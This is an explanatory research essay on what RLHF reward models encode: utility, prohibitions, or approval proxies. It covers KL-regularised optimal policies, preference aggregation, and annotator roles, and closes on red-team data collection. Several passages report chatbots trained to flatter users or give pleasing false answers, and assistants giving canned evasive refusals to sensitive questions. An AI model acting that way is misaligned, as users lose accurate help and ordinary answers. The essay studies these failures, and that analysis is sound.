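# Does RLHF approximate human utility or constrain a model's outputs? What reward models contain and how the question could be tested

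## How RLHF works and what the two readings claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic used it for Gemini and Claude.

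The second network, the reward model, gives each answer a single score. People disagree about what that score represents. Some take it as an estimate of how good the answer is for the people it affects, so that a good answer scores higher than a passable one, and a passable one higher than a poor one. Others take it mainly as a record of what annotators reject, with very low scores for unacceptable answers and similar scores for the rest. A chatbot that has stopped giving instructions for nerve gas is consistent with both readings, so its good behaviour doesn't show which is correct.

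If the reward model's score estimates how good an answer is, a language model that scores higher should serve people better, however high the score already is. If the score records prohibitions, the gains stop once the language model no longer gives prohibited answers. What the language model learns is a separate question, because it may pick up only part of what the reward model contains, or something else that happened to score well.

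### The training process

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At this stage it only continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. The first step in correcting this is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described this step for ChatGPT in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. Pairs of paid participants held many thousands of conversations, in which one mostly asked questions and the other played a machine that answers politely and helpfully. After training on these conversations, the model tends to follow a question with an answer. This fine-tuned model is the reference model for everything that follows.

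Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the best one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write guidelines on what "better" means and crowdworkers interpret them, so that a single choice often combines helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert mentions the eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which had no option for a tie. He adds that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

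The reward model learns from those pairs. Engineers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect numbers with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

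P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That means minimising the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If a reward model gives both answers the same score, its loss on the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

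The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the model's predictions. A score of −4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the loss does not constrain how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another.

Training also turns agreement among annotators into a gap between reward scores. If annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If they pick A 99% of the time, the gap is about 4.6. If they pick A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until training ends or some limit on the network stops it. An answer that everyone rejects therefore tends to score far below the others, while answers that annotators disagree about score close together. The gap doesn't depend on the size of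 the benefit or harm, so a small improvement that every annotator notices produces as wide a gap as a disaster that every annotator notices.

Finally, the language model is trained against the reward model. At this stage it is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the reference model, called the KL penalty, is subtracted from the score.

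By 2026 RLHF was one of several methods used in post-training (the training that follows next-word prediction). Lambert compares it with methods for tasks where an answer can be clearly right: fine-tuning on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the solution to a maths problem or runs a test on code. Developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. AI feedback is an alternative to human preferences for these tasks. Russell told the senators that in constitutional AI, the method Anthropic developed for Claude, the language model ranks and criticises its own outputs against written principles. He added that nobody can guarantee that machine rankings are comparable to human ones, and Lambert still lists the balance between human and AI feedback as an open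 question.

Human comparisons are still used, though. Lambert reports that Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses. Training still relies on human preferences for tasks where nobody can look up the answer, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to find out whether the reward is right.

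The mathematics below is the same whether a human or a model provides the feedback. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) accordingly treats human and AI feedback as one family of methods, and disputes that either aligns models with human values.

### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the policy maximised reward and nothing else. Its best move would be to find the single highest-scoring answer and give that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In experiments the symptoms are repetitive text and a loss of fluency. The KL penalty is there to prevent it. Writing p for the policy and p₀ for the reference model, the objective for one prompt is:

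J(p) = average reward of answers drawn from p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from p, of log(p(y)/p₀(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference model.

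This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over answers drawn from p, so they combine into one:

J(p) = average of [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

Take the factor −β outside and move the reward into the logarithm:

J(p) = −β × average of log( p(y) / ( p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The quantity p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution over answers. Its only defect is that it doesn't sum to one. Call the sum Z, divide by it, and name the result q:

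q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting q into the objective gives:

J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ q)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q. After ideal training, the probability of any answer is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

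Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an AI agent's states and actions, not just single replies.

The formula is easier to grasp as a statement about odds. For any two answers to the same prompt:

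q(A) / q(B) = ( p₀(A) / p₀(B) ) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

At β = 1, the last factor equals the odds in favour of A under the Bradley–Terry model, so the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. If the reference model writes B five times as often as A, and annotators prefer A by seven to one, the trained model writes A 1.4 times as often as B. At β = 0.5, the annotators' odds are squared, and the trained model writes A nearly ten times as often as B. A reward model can therefore rank two answers correctly and still produce the wrong policy, because the gap between their scores determines how far the probabilities move.

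All of this describes a target that actual training runs only approach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a reward that misstates what people want from a policy that falls short of q. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward during training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian account but notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with simply stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. At that distance, the penalty yields more of the learned reward, but no more of the true reward that the learned one is supposed to track. PPO also discourages large policy changes at each step. So q is a better guide to the direction in which training pushes a model than to the exact final percentages.

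Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, using methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO relies on rearranging the formula for q to give r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant, so a fully trained policy and its reference model together determine the reward. Christian and colleagues note that such methods capture equivalent preference relationships from the data. The question of what the reward represents still applies, because the policy now carries the reward implicitly.

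### A reward that only forbids

Now take the crudest possible reward. Every allowed answer scores 0. Every flagged answer, meaning one that annotators or a written policy mark as unacceptable, scores −M for some large M. Put these into the formula. An allowed answer keeps its original weight p₀(y), because exp(0) is 1. A flagged answer's weight shrinks by the factor exp(−M/β), which vanishes as M grows relative to β. What remains of Z is the total probability that the reference model gave to allowed answers:

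q(y) = p₀(y) / p₀(allowed) for every allowed answer, and q(y) = 0 for every flagged one

This is the textbook definition of a conditional probability. The trained policy is the reference model conditioned on not being flagged.

Korbak and colleagues derive the same distribution by multiplying the reference probability by a yes-or-no indicator instead of an exponentiated reward. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Sentences with curses get probability zero, and all other sentences keep their relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues also describe a way to sample from this distribution without training: let the original model write, throw away any unacceptable answer, and draw again. When the reward only forbids answers, RLHF therefore amounts to building this filter into the model's weights. The trained model inherits any ranking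 of allowed answers from next-word prediction and supervised fine-tuning. Without the KL penalty, the objective would not determine a ranking, since any mixture of allowed answers earns the same average reward of zero.

A filter can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If the reference model complies with a request for a nerve-gas recipe 99 times in 100, and annotators flag every compliant answer, the conditioned model refuses every time. The KL divergence from the reference model is −log p₀(allowed), which is 4.6 here, compared with about 0.1 for a prompt on which the reference model gives a flagged answer one time in ten. A large change in behaviour after RLHF is therefore not evidence that the reward contained fine gradations of quality.

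### Three readings of the reward

The two views from the opening need more precise definitions, and a third view needs to be added. Utility here means how good an answer is for the people it affects, first the user but also anyone else who bears the consequences, measured on a scale where the size of differences matters.

On the utility reading, reward rises with utility across the whole range of answers to a prompt. A harmless answer scores higher than a harmful one, and a very good answer scores higher than a good one.

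On the constraint reading, reward mainly separates flagged answers from the rest and tells us little about order among the rest. (The KL penalty also "constrains" the policy, in the sense of holding it near the reference model. That is a different matter and belongs to every version of the story.)

In the proxy reading, reward is graded across all answers, as in the utility reading, but it tracks something other than utility. The obvious candidate is immediate approval, which is how much an annotator likes the look of an answer in the minute or two they spend on it.

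Taken literally, the constraint reading implies that all unflagged answers have equal scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators comparing two of them would then choose each one half the time. The defensible version is only that the score gap between unflagged and flagged answers is much larger than the gaps among unflagged answers, and that those smaller gaps carry little information about utility.

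The utility reading goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), one utility function can represent them all. Lambert says RLHF relies on this result to justify fitting a single number, but that essentially none of its conditions hold. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices get complicated. The theorem therefore can't guarantee the utility reading, but a reward could still track utility roughly, and many useful measurements have no theorem behind them. A more basic problem is that even if every axiom held, the function would represent the preferences of the annotator, who is usually not the person who needed the answer.

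Evidence against the utility reading does not by itself support the constraint reading. If a reward model reliably scores a flattering wrong answer above a blunt correct one, the utility reading fails for that pair. But the reward model also clearly ranks one answer above the other when nobody flagged either, which should be rare under the constraint reading. The finding therefore counts against both readings and favours the proxy reading. Very low scores for harmful answers do not help decide between the three readings, since all of them predict such scores. Nearly flat scores among unflagged answers would support the constraint reading, as would an order among them that has no stable relation to anything people care about.

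### Four answers under three rewards

A prompt with four possible answers, with β set to 1, illustrates the difference. The reference model gives the excellent answer with probability 0.1, the adequate one with 0.5, the poor one with 0.3 and the harmful one with 0.1. Each cell below shows the reward and then the probability after ideal training.

| Answer | Reference model | Graded by utility | Forbids only | Graded by approval |
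|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 | 3 → 0.55 | 0 → 0.11 | 1 → 0.03 |
| Adequate | 0.5 | 1 → 0.37 | 0 → 0.56 | 3 → 0.95 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0 → 0.08 | 0 → 0.33 | 0 → 0.03 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −4 → 0.0005 | −10 → 0.000005 | −4 → 0.0002 |

Each probability in the table's utility column is the answer's reference probability times the exponential of its reward, divided by Z, the sum of these products for all four answers. The products are 0.1 × 20.1 = 2.01 for the excellent answer, 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 for the adequate one, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the poor one, and 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018 for the harmful one, so Z is 3.67.

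All three rewards eliminate the harmful answer, so a safety test that looked only for harmful answers would pass all three policies. With the utility-graded reward, the excellent answer overtakes the adequate one as the most common. The forbidding reward raises the probability of every remaining answer by the same factor, 1/0.9. The excellent, adequate and poor answers therefore stay in their old ratio of one to five to three, and the model improves only by losing the harmful answer. The approval-graded reward swaps the scores of the excellent and adequate answers, as might happen if the adequate answer were more confident and agreeable. The excellent answer then falls from one time in ten to less than one in thirty. The poor answer also becomes rare, so users fare better on average, but they were more likely to get the excellent answer from the reference model.

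Lowering β, which amounts to optimising harder, makes them differ more. At β = 0.5, the utility-graded reward raises the excellent answer to 91%, while the approval-graded reward raises the adequate one above 99%. The forbidding reward leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed answers unchanged because it scores them all equally.

### Who has described RLHF in which way

Research papers often use language that fits the utility reading. Christian and colleagues write that reward models "directly encode human value judgments" and call them the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems. They contrast reward models with finished chatbots, in which the KL penalty and refusal training obscure those values. But they also call reward models proxies and, given their results, question how suitable they are as proxies, so it would be unfair to say they endorse the utility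 reading. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who worked on the method early on, describes the aim as having humans evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then training the model to favour the actions they rate highly. If annotators did judge expected consequences, and judged them well, the utility reading would follow more or less directly, but whether they do is an empirical question.

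People explaining RLHF to the public more often describe it as a constraint. Russell told CNN (2023) that a model trained only on text will advise people on making chemical weapons, and that RLHF is "just a technical term for saying, 'Good dog!' and 'Bad dog!'". He explained only the "Bad dog!" part, which the trainer says when the model says something it shouldn't, hoping that it won't do so again. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats such training as a way to control what models produce. It accepts that this can also be called "aligning" models with their developers' policies or guardrails, but leaves the broader question of human values to AI alignment research. Korbak and colleagues also open their paper by describing reinforcement learning as a way to penalise language models for undesirable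 features such as offensiveness.

Two months after the CNN interview, Russell gave the Senate a more graded account. He said people rank ChatGPT's answers for appropriateness, accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics, and the system learns "a quality metric for answers" from these rankings. The effects he then listed were all reductions in bad outputs, including racist and sexist remarks, improper legal and medical advice, advice on how to commit suicide, and help with bioweapons. He said RLHF reduces the frequency of such answers, "although not to zero". These statements are compatible because the quality metric describes the reward model, while the list describes the trained chatbot's behavior. In the four-answer example, too, one of the most visible effects of a fully graded reward is that the harmful answer nearly disappears, though any finite penalty leaves it with a nonzero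 probability.

Lambert makes the clearest case for the proxy reading. He points out that engineers train a reward model to predict choices but want it to produce a good policy, and it can do the first well without doing the second. He calls the accuracy scores used to rank reward models "a proxy for a proxy". ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, a later interview with Russell for an Estonian science portal, summarises him as holding a similar view, that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please users with the answers they expect, even when those answers are false.

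All three descriptions come from the same man, and there is no reason to think he ever meant to choose between them. Most people who talk about RLHF this way describe whichever part of it suits the occasion. Their remarks are good evidence of how people in the field talk, but not of what reward models contain.

They may also all be partly right, because developers ask RLHF to do more than one job. Peter Kirgis notes in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) that the same procedure is used to make outputs "safe" and to match them to a wide variety of human preferences in tasks such as planning and summarisation. A reward model trained for both could easily act almost as a pure prohibition on prompts where people had been trying to extract something dangerous, and make fine distinctions between outputs on prompts where they had been comparing summaries. How far that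 is true depends first on what the annotators were responding to when they picked one answer over the other.

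## What a human comparison records

The phrase "human feedback" covers quite different tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor read a prompt, often one written by a customer, guessed what its writer wanted, and ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, contractors put helpfulness first in the data used to train the reward model. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was, in the paper's words, "what we really care about".

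*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and stricter operation that Nvidia has since run with more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not consult a language model. For each pair, they either chose a point on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", or marked neither answer as valid. They then wrote a sentence or two of justification. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has simpler guidelines. Sixteen annotators first complete a calibration step to align how they interpret four evaluation dimensions. Each then sees two reports side by side, must prefer one, and records the main reason.

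These are among the few projects that have published their procedures. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The instructions behind the leading commercial chatbots may therefore be quite different from the published ones.

In all these projects the annotator sees little besides text. The InstructGPT contractors were not the users, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a user's intention could differ from the contractor's guess. They also asked contractors at first whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and an answer's utility depends on that use. A choice also compares only the answers shown. Lambert points out that all of them may be wrong,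 in which case the annotator is choosing the least bad one.

We can infer utility from such a choice only under several assumptions, any of which can be false even if the others are true. Annotators were trying to judge how good each answer would be for the people it affects, and could do so accurately. They share a scale and make errors of similar size. The reward model attributes each choice to the feature that caused it.

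### Whose judgement is it?

What annotators try to judge depends on why they were asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate.

In the first, extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. If the designers disagree with a judgement, they have no reason to keep it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for annotation work partly by how well the applicants' rankings matched their own.

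The second is evidence, where annotators know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, where the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter the workers by agreement.

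In the third role, authority, annotators get to decide because they are a representative sample of the people the system affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they think it is mistaken.

The utility reading fits best with evidence about facts, provided the fact in question is how good an answer is for people. The reward can then be right or wrong about something outside the annotator's opinion, as an estimate has to be. Evidence about a community's preferences fits less well, because the reward then estimates what people like, which is an estimate of their good only if the two coincide. Under extension, the reward estimates the designers' opinion. Coyne allows for designers who want annotators to track some independent standard, and in that case the annotators share that aim, but a developer has to choose and instruct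 them accordingly. Under authority there is nothing to estimate, because the annotators' vote decides the question. One of Coyne's examples of this role is the question of whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all. The answer is a permission or a prohibition, which is what a reward contains on the constraint reading.

Few instructions make clear whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious contractor could take that to mean company policy, community standards or their own view. Coyne expects the result to be a hodgepodge of all three, and suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. He proposes splitting the task so that experts judge factual accuracy, a representative sample of people reports what counts as offensive, designers set the tone,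 and a panel with real authority decides when a model should take sides in politics. A single "which is better?" question can't serve all these purposes at once, so there is no one consistent judgment for a reward model fitted to the answers to predict accurately.

### How often and how strongly

Even when the role is clear and every annotator judges honestly and correctly, the fitted reward can rank the answers wrongly. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Mean utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Each comparison records only the winner, so the data would be the same if the 40% valued B at 1,000.

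Training the policy can make this worse. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

When the choices come from one person, the Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate how far apart two answers are in value from how often she chooses one over the other. This works if she has a single scale and makes slips of a steady size, because she then confuses two answers more often the closer they are in value. RLHF applies the same formula to a crowd. A 60–40 split in a crowd can mean that everybody is a little unsure, or that two groups want different things and are each quite certain, but the formula treats both cases as if everybody were a little unsure.

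Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the formula does in the second case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their mood, or the instruction they were following. Their example is a chatbot advising school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a moment's reading but means poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

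Their main theorem shows that preference learning combines such votes by Borda count, an old voting rule that here ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others. When the Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate matches its average actual win rate, apart from a small correction for regularisation. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes only how real reward models tend to rank answers.

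Adding a third answer to the comparisons can reverse how the fitted reward ranks the first two. Suppose 60% of annotators value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the other 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest mean utility, 6 against 1.4 for B, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the other answers. But every annotator prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70% and A's is only 60%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all three pairs gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. The fitted reward can therefore rank two answers in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the answer with higher mean utility in every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general terms.

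They also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of possible answers it beats for each person, averaged over people. An answer that one person finds slightly better than the rest and an answer that saves another person's college place count equally if each is that person's top choice. Where utilities are roughly bell-shaped, this shrinks extreme benefits and harms.

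Not everyone will consider this a defect. The example assumes that a gain of 10 to one group can be weighed against a gain of 1 to another, and some philosophers and economists reject such comparisons between people. If the annotators are exercising authority, giving each one an equal vote may be fair. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their result does show, however, that the score can't be treated as mean utility without further argument.

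### Judging by regret

Annotators may also be judging something other than the worth of what they see. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) begin with people comparing short clips of agents that act step by step. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, whereas the usual assumption is that people add up the reward earned within the clip. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both lose two points, so people who added up reward would be indifferent between them, but hardly anyone would be. The clip towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the clip away from it has a regret of 4, for the two wasted steps and the two steps needed to get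 back.

The matching quantity for a single action is the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q* is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, and V* is the total from acting optimally from s onwards. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If people judge by regret, a model fitted to their choices approximates A*, although engineers still call it the reward. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did. The experiments in this paper use computer-generated preferences in small grid worlds, so they test the mathematics but not whether people judge by regret.

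The two accounts barely differ for a single answer from a language model. Knox and colleagues show that they coincide when both clips start from the same situation, involve no chance, and end the task. An answer that closes the conversation meets those conditions. V* is then the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss, and both accounts give the same gaps between answers. They still differ in what a score of zero means. The best possible answer to a trivial question and the best possible answer to an urgent medical one both have an advantage of zero, though the medical answer does far more good.

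Developers commonly train a chatbot as if each reply were the whole task. This is an odd way to use a reward, since rewards are supposed to add up over time, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes what comes later. In a longer conversation, for example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing yet but may lead to a better answer, so an annotator who judges by regret would give it credit. That would bring the score closer to utility than the usual account suggests.

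The annotator has to imagine the rest of the conversation. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with human participants which found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple priming can shift those beliefs. The paper gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If annotators wrongly assume the car drives perfectly, their preferences may lead it to drive off the cliff. Similarly, an annotator who overestimates a chatbot's abilities could overrate its clarifying questions.

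### Which difference mattered

Two answers to the same prompt differ in length, tone, layout, accuracy and many smaller ways, and we can't tell from the annotator's choice alone which of these decided it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, call this under-determination. Their example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that she wanted small classes or the liberal arts, not that she preferred names early in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference in its representation of the options as an equally plausible cause. If people chose answers for their accuracy but the model attributes those choices to bullet points, the policy will learn to write bullet points.

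Their remedy is to have a language model list the reasons someone might have for each choice, condense these into a small set of named dimensions, and restrict the preference model to those. For chatbot answers they found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance. These dimensions account for about 6% of the variation in how pairs of answers differ, compared with 15% to 17% for similar sets in moral dilemmas, films and wines. The figure describes differences between the texts as one encoder represents them, so it doesn't mean that 94% of human choices lack an explanation. A reward model for chatbot answers could therefore mistakenly reward many differences between them.

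Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the remedy on people in only two domains, moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants in each and 20 choices per person. Using the named dimensions instead of an equal number of random ones raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also let participants correct the model's guesses about their reasons, which improved accuracy further in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, film viewers could only confirm or delete a guess. They clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better than the one it replaced.

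To study why people prefer one chatbot answer to another, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o explain 18,319 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 distinct preferences, and 21 broad categories cover more than 89% of them. Clarity appears in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%, and most comparisons involve more than one category. Fifty people then looked at a sample of the votes and picked likely reasons from a list. They chose "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

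The study doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the original voters never gave their reasons and the fifty raters were explaining strangers' votes from a list that already included GPT-4o's suggestion. It shows that people find a short list of reasons plausible. Even so, it counts somewhat against the constraint reading, at least in everyday chat, since clarity and thoroughness are matters of degree and voters were apparently ranking answers that nobody would have forbidden. It doesn't decide between the utility and proxy readings. A clear and thorough answer usually serves the reader, but readers can judge clarity much more easily than accuracy.

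### What more data would fix

Some of these problems are noise that averages out over many comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden influences behave like independent random errors with the same distribution for every answer, preference learning recovers the order of mean utility. Mistakes from tiredness and stray clicks are roughly of this kind. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also suggests that reward models learn more than the quirks of particular people. Its reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors inside it.

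More data can also reduce under-determination if the new comparisons separate features that occurred together in the old ones. Pairs of equal length that differ in accuracy would show how much accuracy matters. But if the confident answer is also the correct one in every pair, more such pairs won't separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness. More data also won't remove a bias that annotators share. Lambert mentions the tendencies to judge an answer by its opening and to favor length and flattery, and a larger dataset from the same people would only measure these biases more precisely.

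Collecting more comparisons cannot recover how strongly people prefer an answer. In the 60–40 example, changing the 10 to 0.5 lowers the mean utility of B from 4 to 0.2, which makes A the better answer, but every vote stays the same. No method that uses only the votes can get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons do not always determine how answers rank by mean utility.

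Annotators can be asked how strongly they prefer an answer, as Nvidia did, but their ratings are comparable only if they use the scale in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor mostly called an answer "better", while the combined judgements from another vendor clustered around a tie. They suspect that the first vendor trained its staff to give firmer judgements, though its prompts may also have been harder.

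Another option is to model the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores when each set was used alone, but only 0.53 when the two were pooled, so the method detected the conflict without any label for it. They then scored each answer by the low end of its spread. In the better of two versions, the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a trick prompt 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. The spread shows that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose objections should count, and using the low end is one such decision.

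Ordinary data cleaning involves a similar decision, but a less visible one. Nvidia kept the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five annotators split three to two, as in the 60–40 example, this rule keeps the annotations from the three who slightly prefer A and drops those from the two who stood to gain ten times as much from B, so the reward model trains only on votes for A.

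## How refusal and red-team data shape the reward model

The constraint reading is most plausible for comparisons in which someone was trying to get a harmful answer. Developers collect such comparisons on purpose. The best-known collection is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic made in 2022 and developers still use widely. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 500 public reward models trained on it in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*.

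### Who wrote the attacks and what they labelled

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers talked to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with questions, documents or plans, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the harmlessness task did red teaming, which means trying to draw harmful answers out of a model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or goading it into abusive language. They chose the more harmful answer at each turn, and Anthropic then treated the other one as preferred in training.

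In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), participants wrote a short description of their planned attack before they began, and chose their own topics according to how much unpleasantness they could tolerate. They talked to one of four types of model without knowing which. Three of the types had some safety intervention. The researchers experimented with asking participants to rate how harmful and how actionable each answer was. But the harmlessness reward model was trained on pairs with one answer labelled as worse, so its training data did not record how much worse.

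Whether a worker names the better answer or the worse one makes no difference for a single pair, but it affects the rest of the conversation, which continues from the chosen answer. Bai and colleagues write that helpfulness conversations therefore go "up" in desirability and harmlessness conversations go "down". They wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, and they acknowledge that this approach is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Because red-team conversations follow the worse answer at every turn, the data probably contain few examples of a model handling a difficult request well from start to finish.

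### Why evasive answers won

Assistants trained on these data often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, suggests this happened because the researchers had simply asked workers which answer was more harmless, and an evasive answer is completely harmless. According to a footnote, choosing the more harmful answer at every turn may also have contributed.

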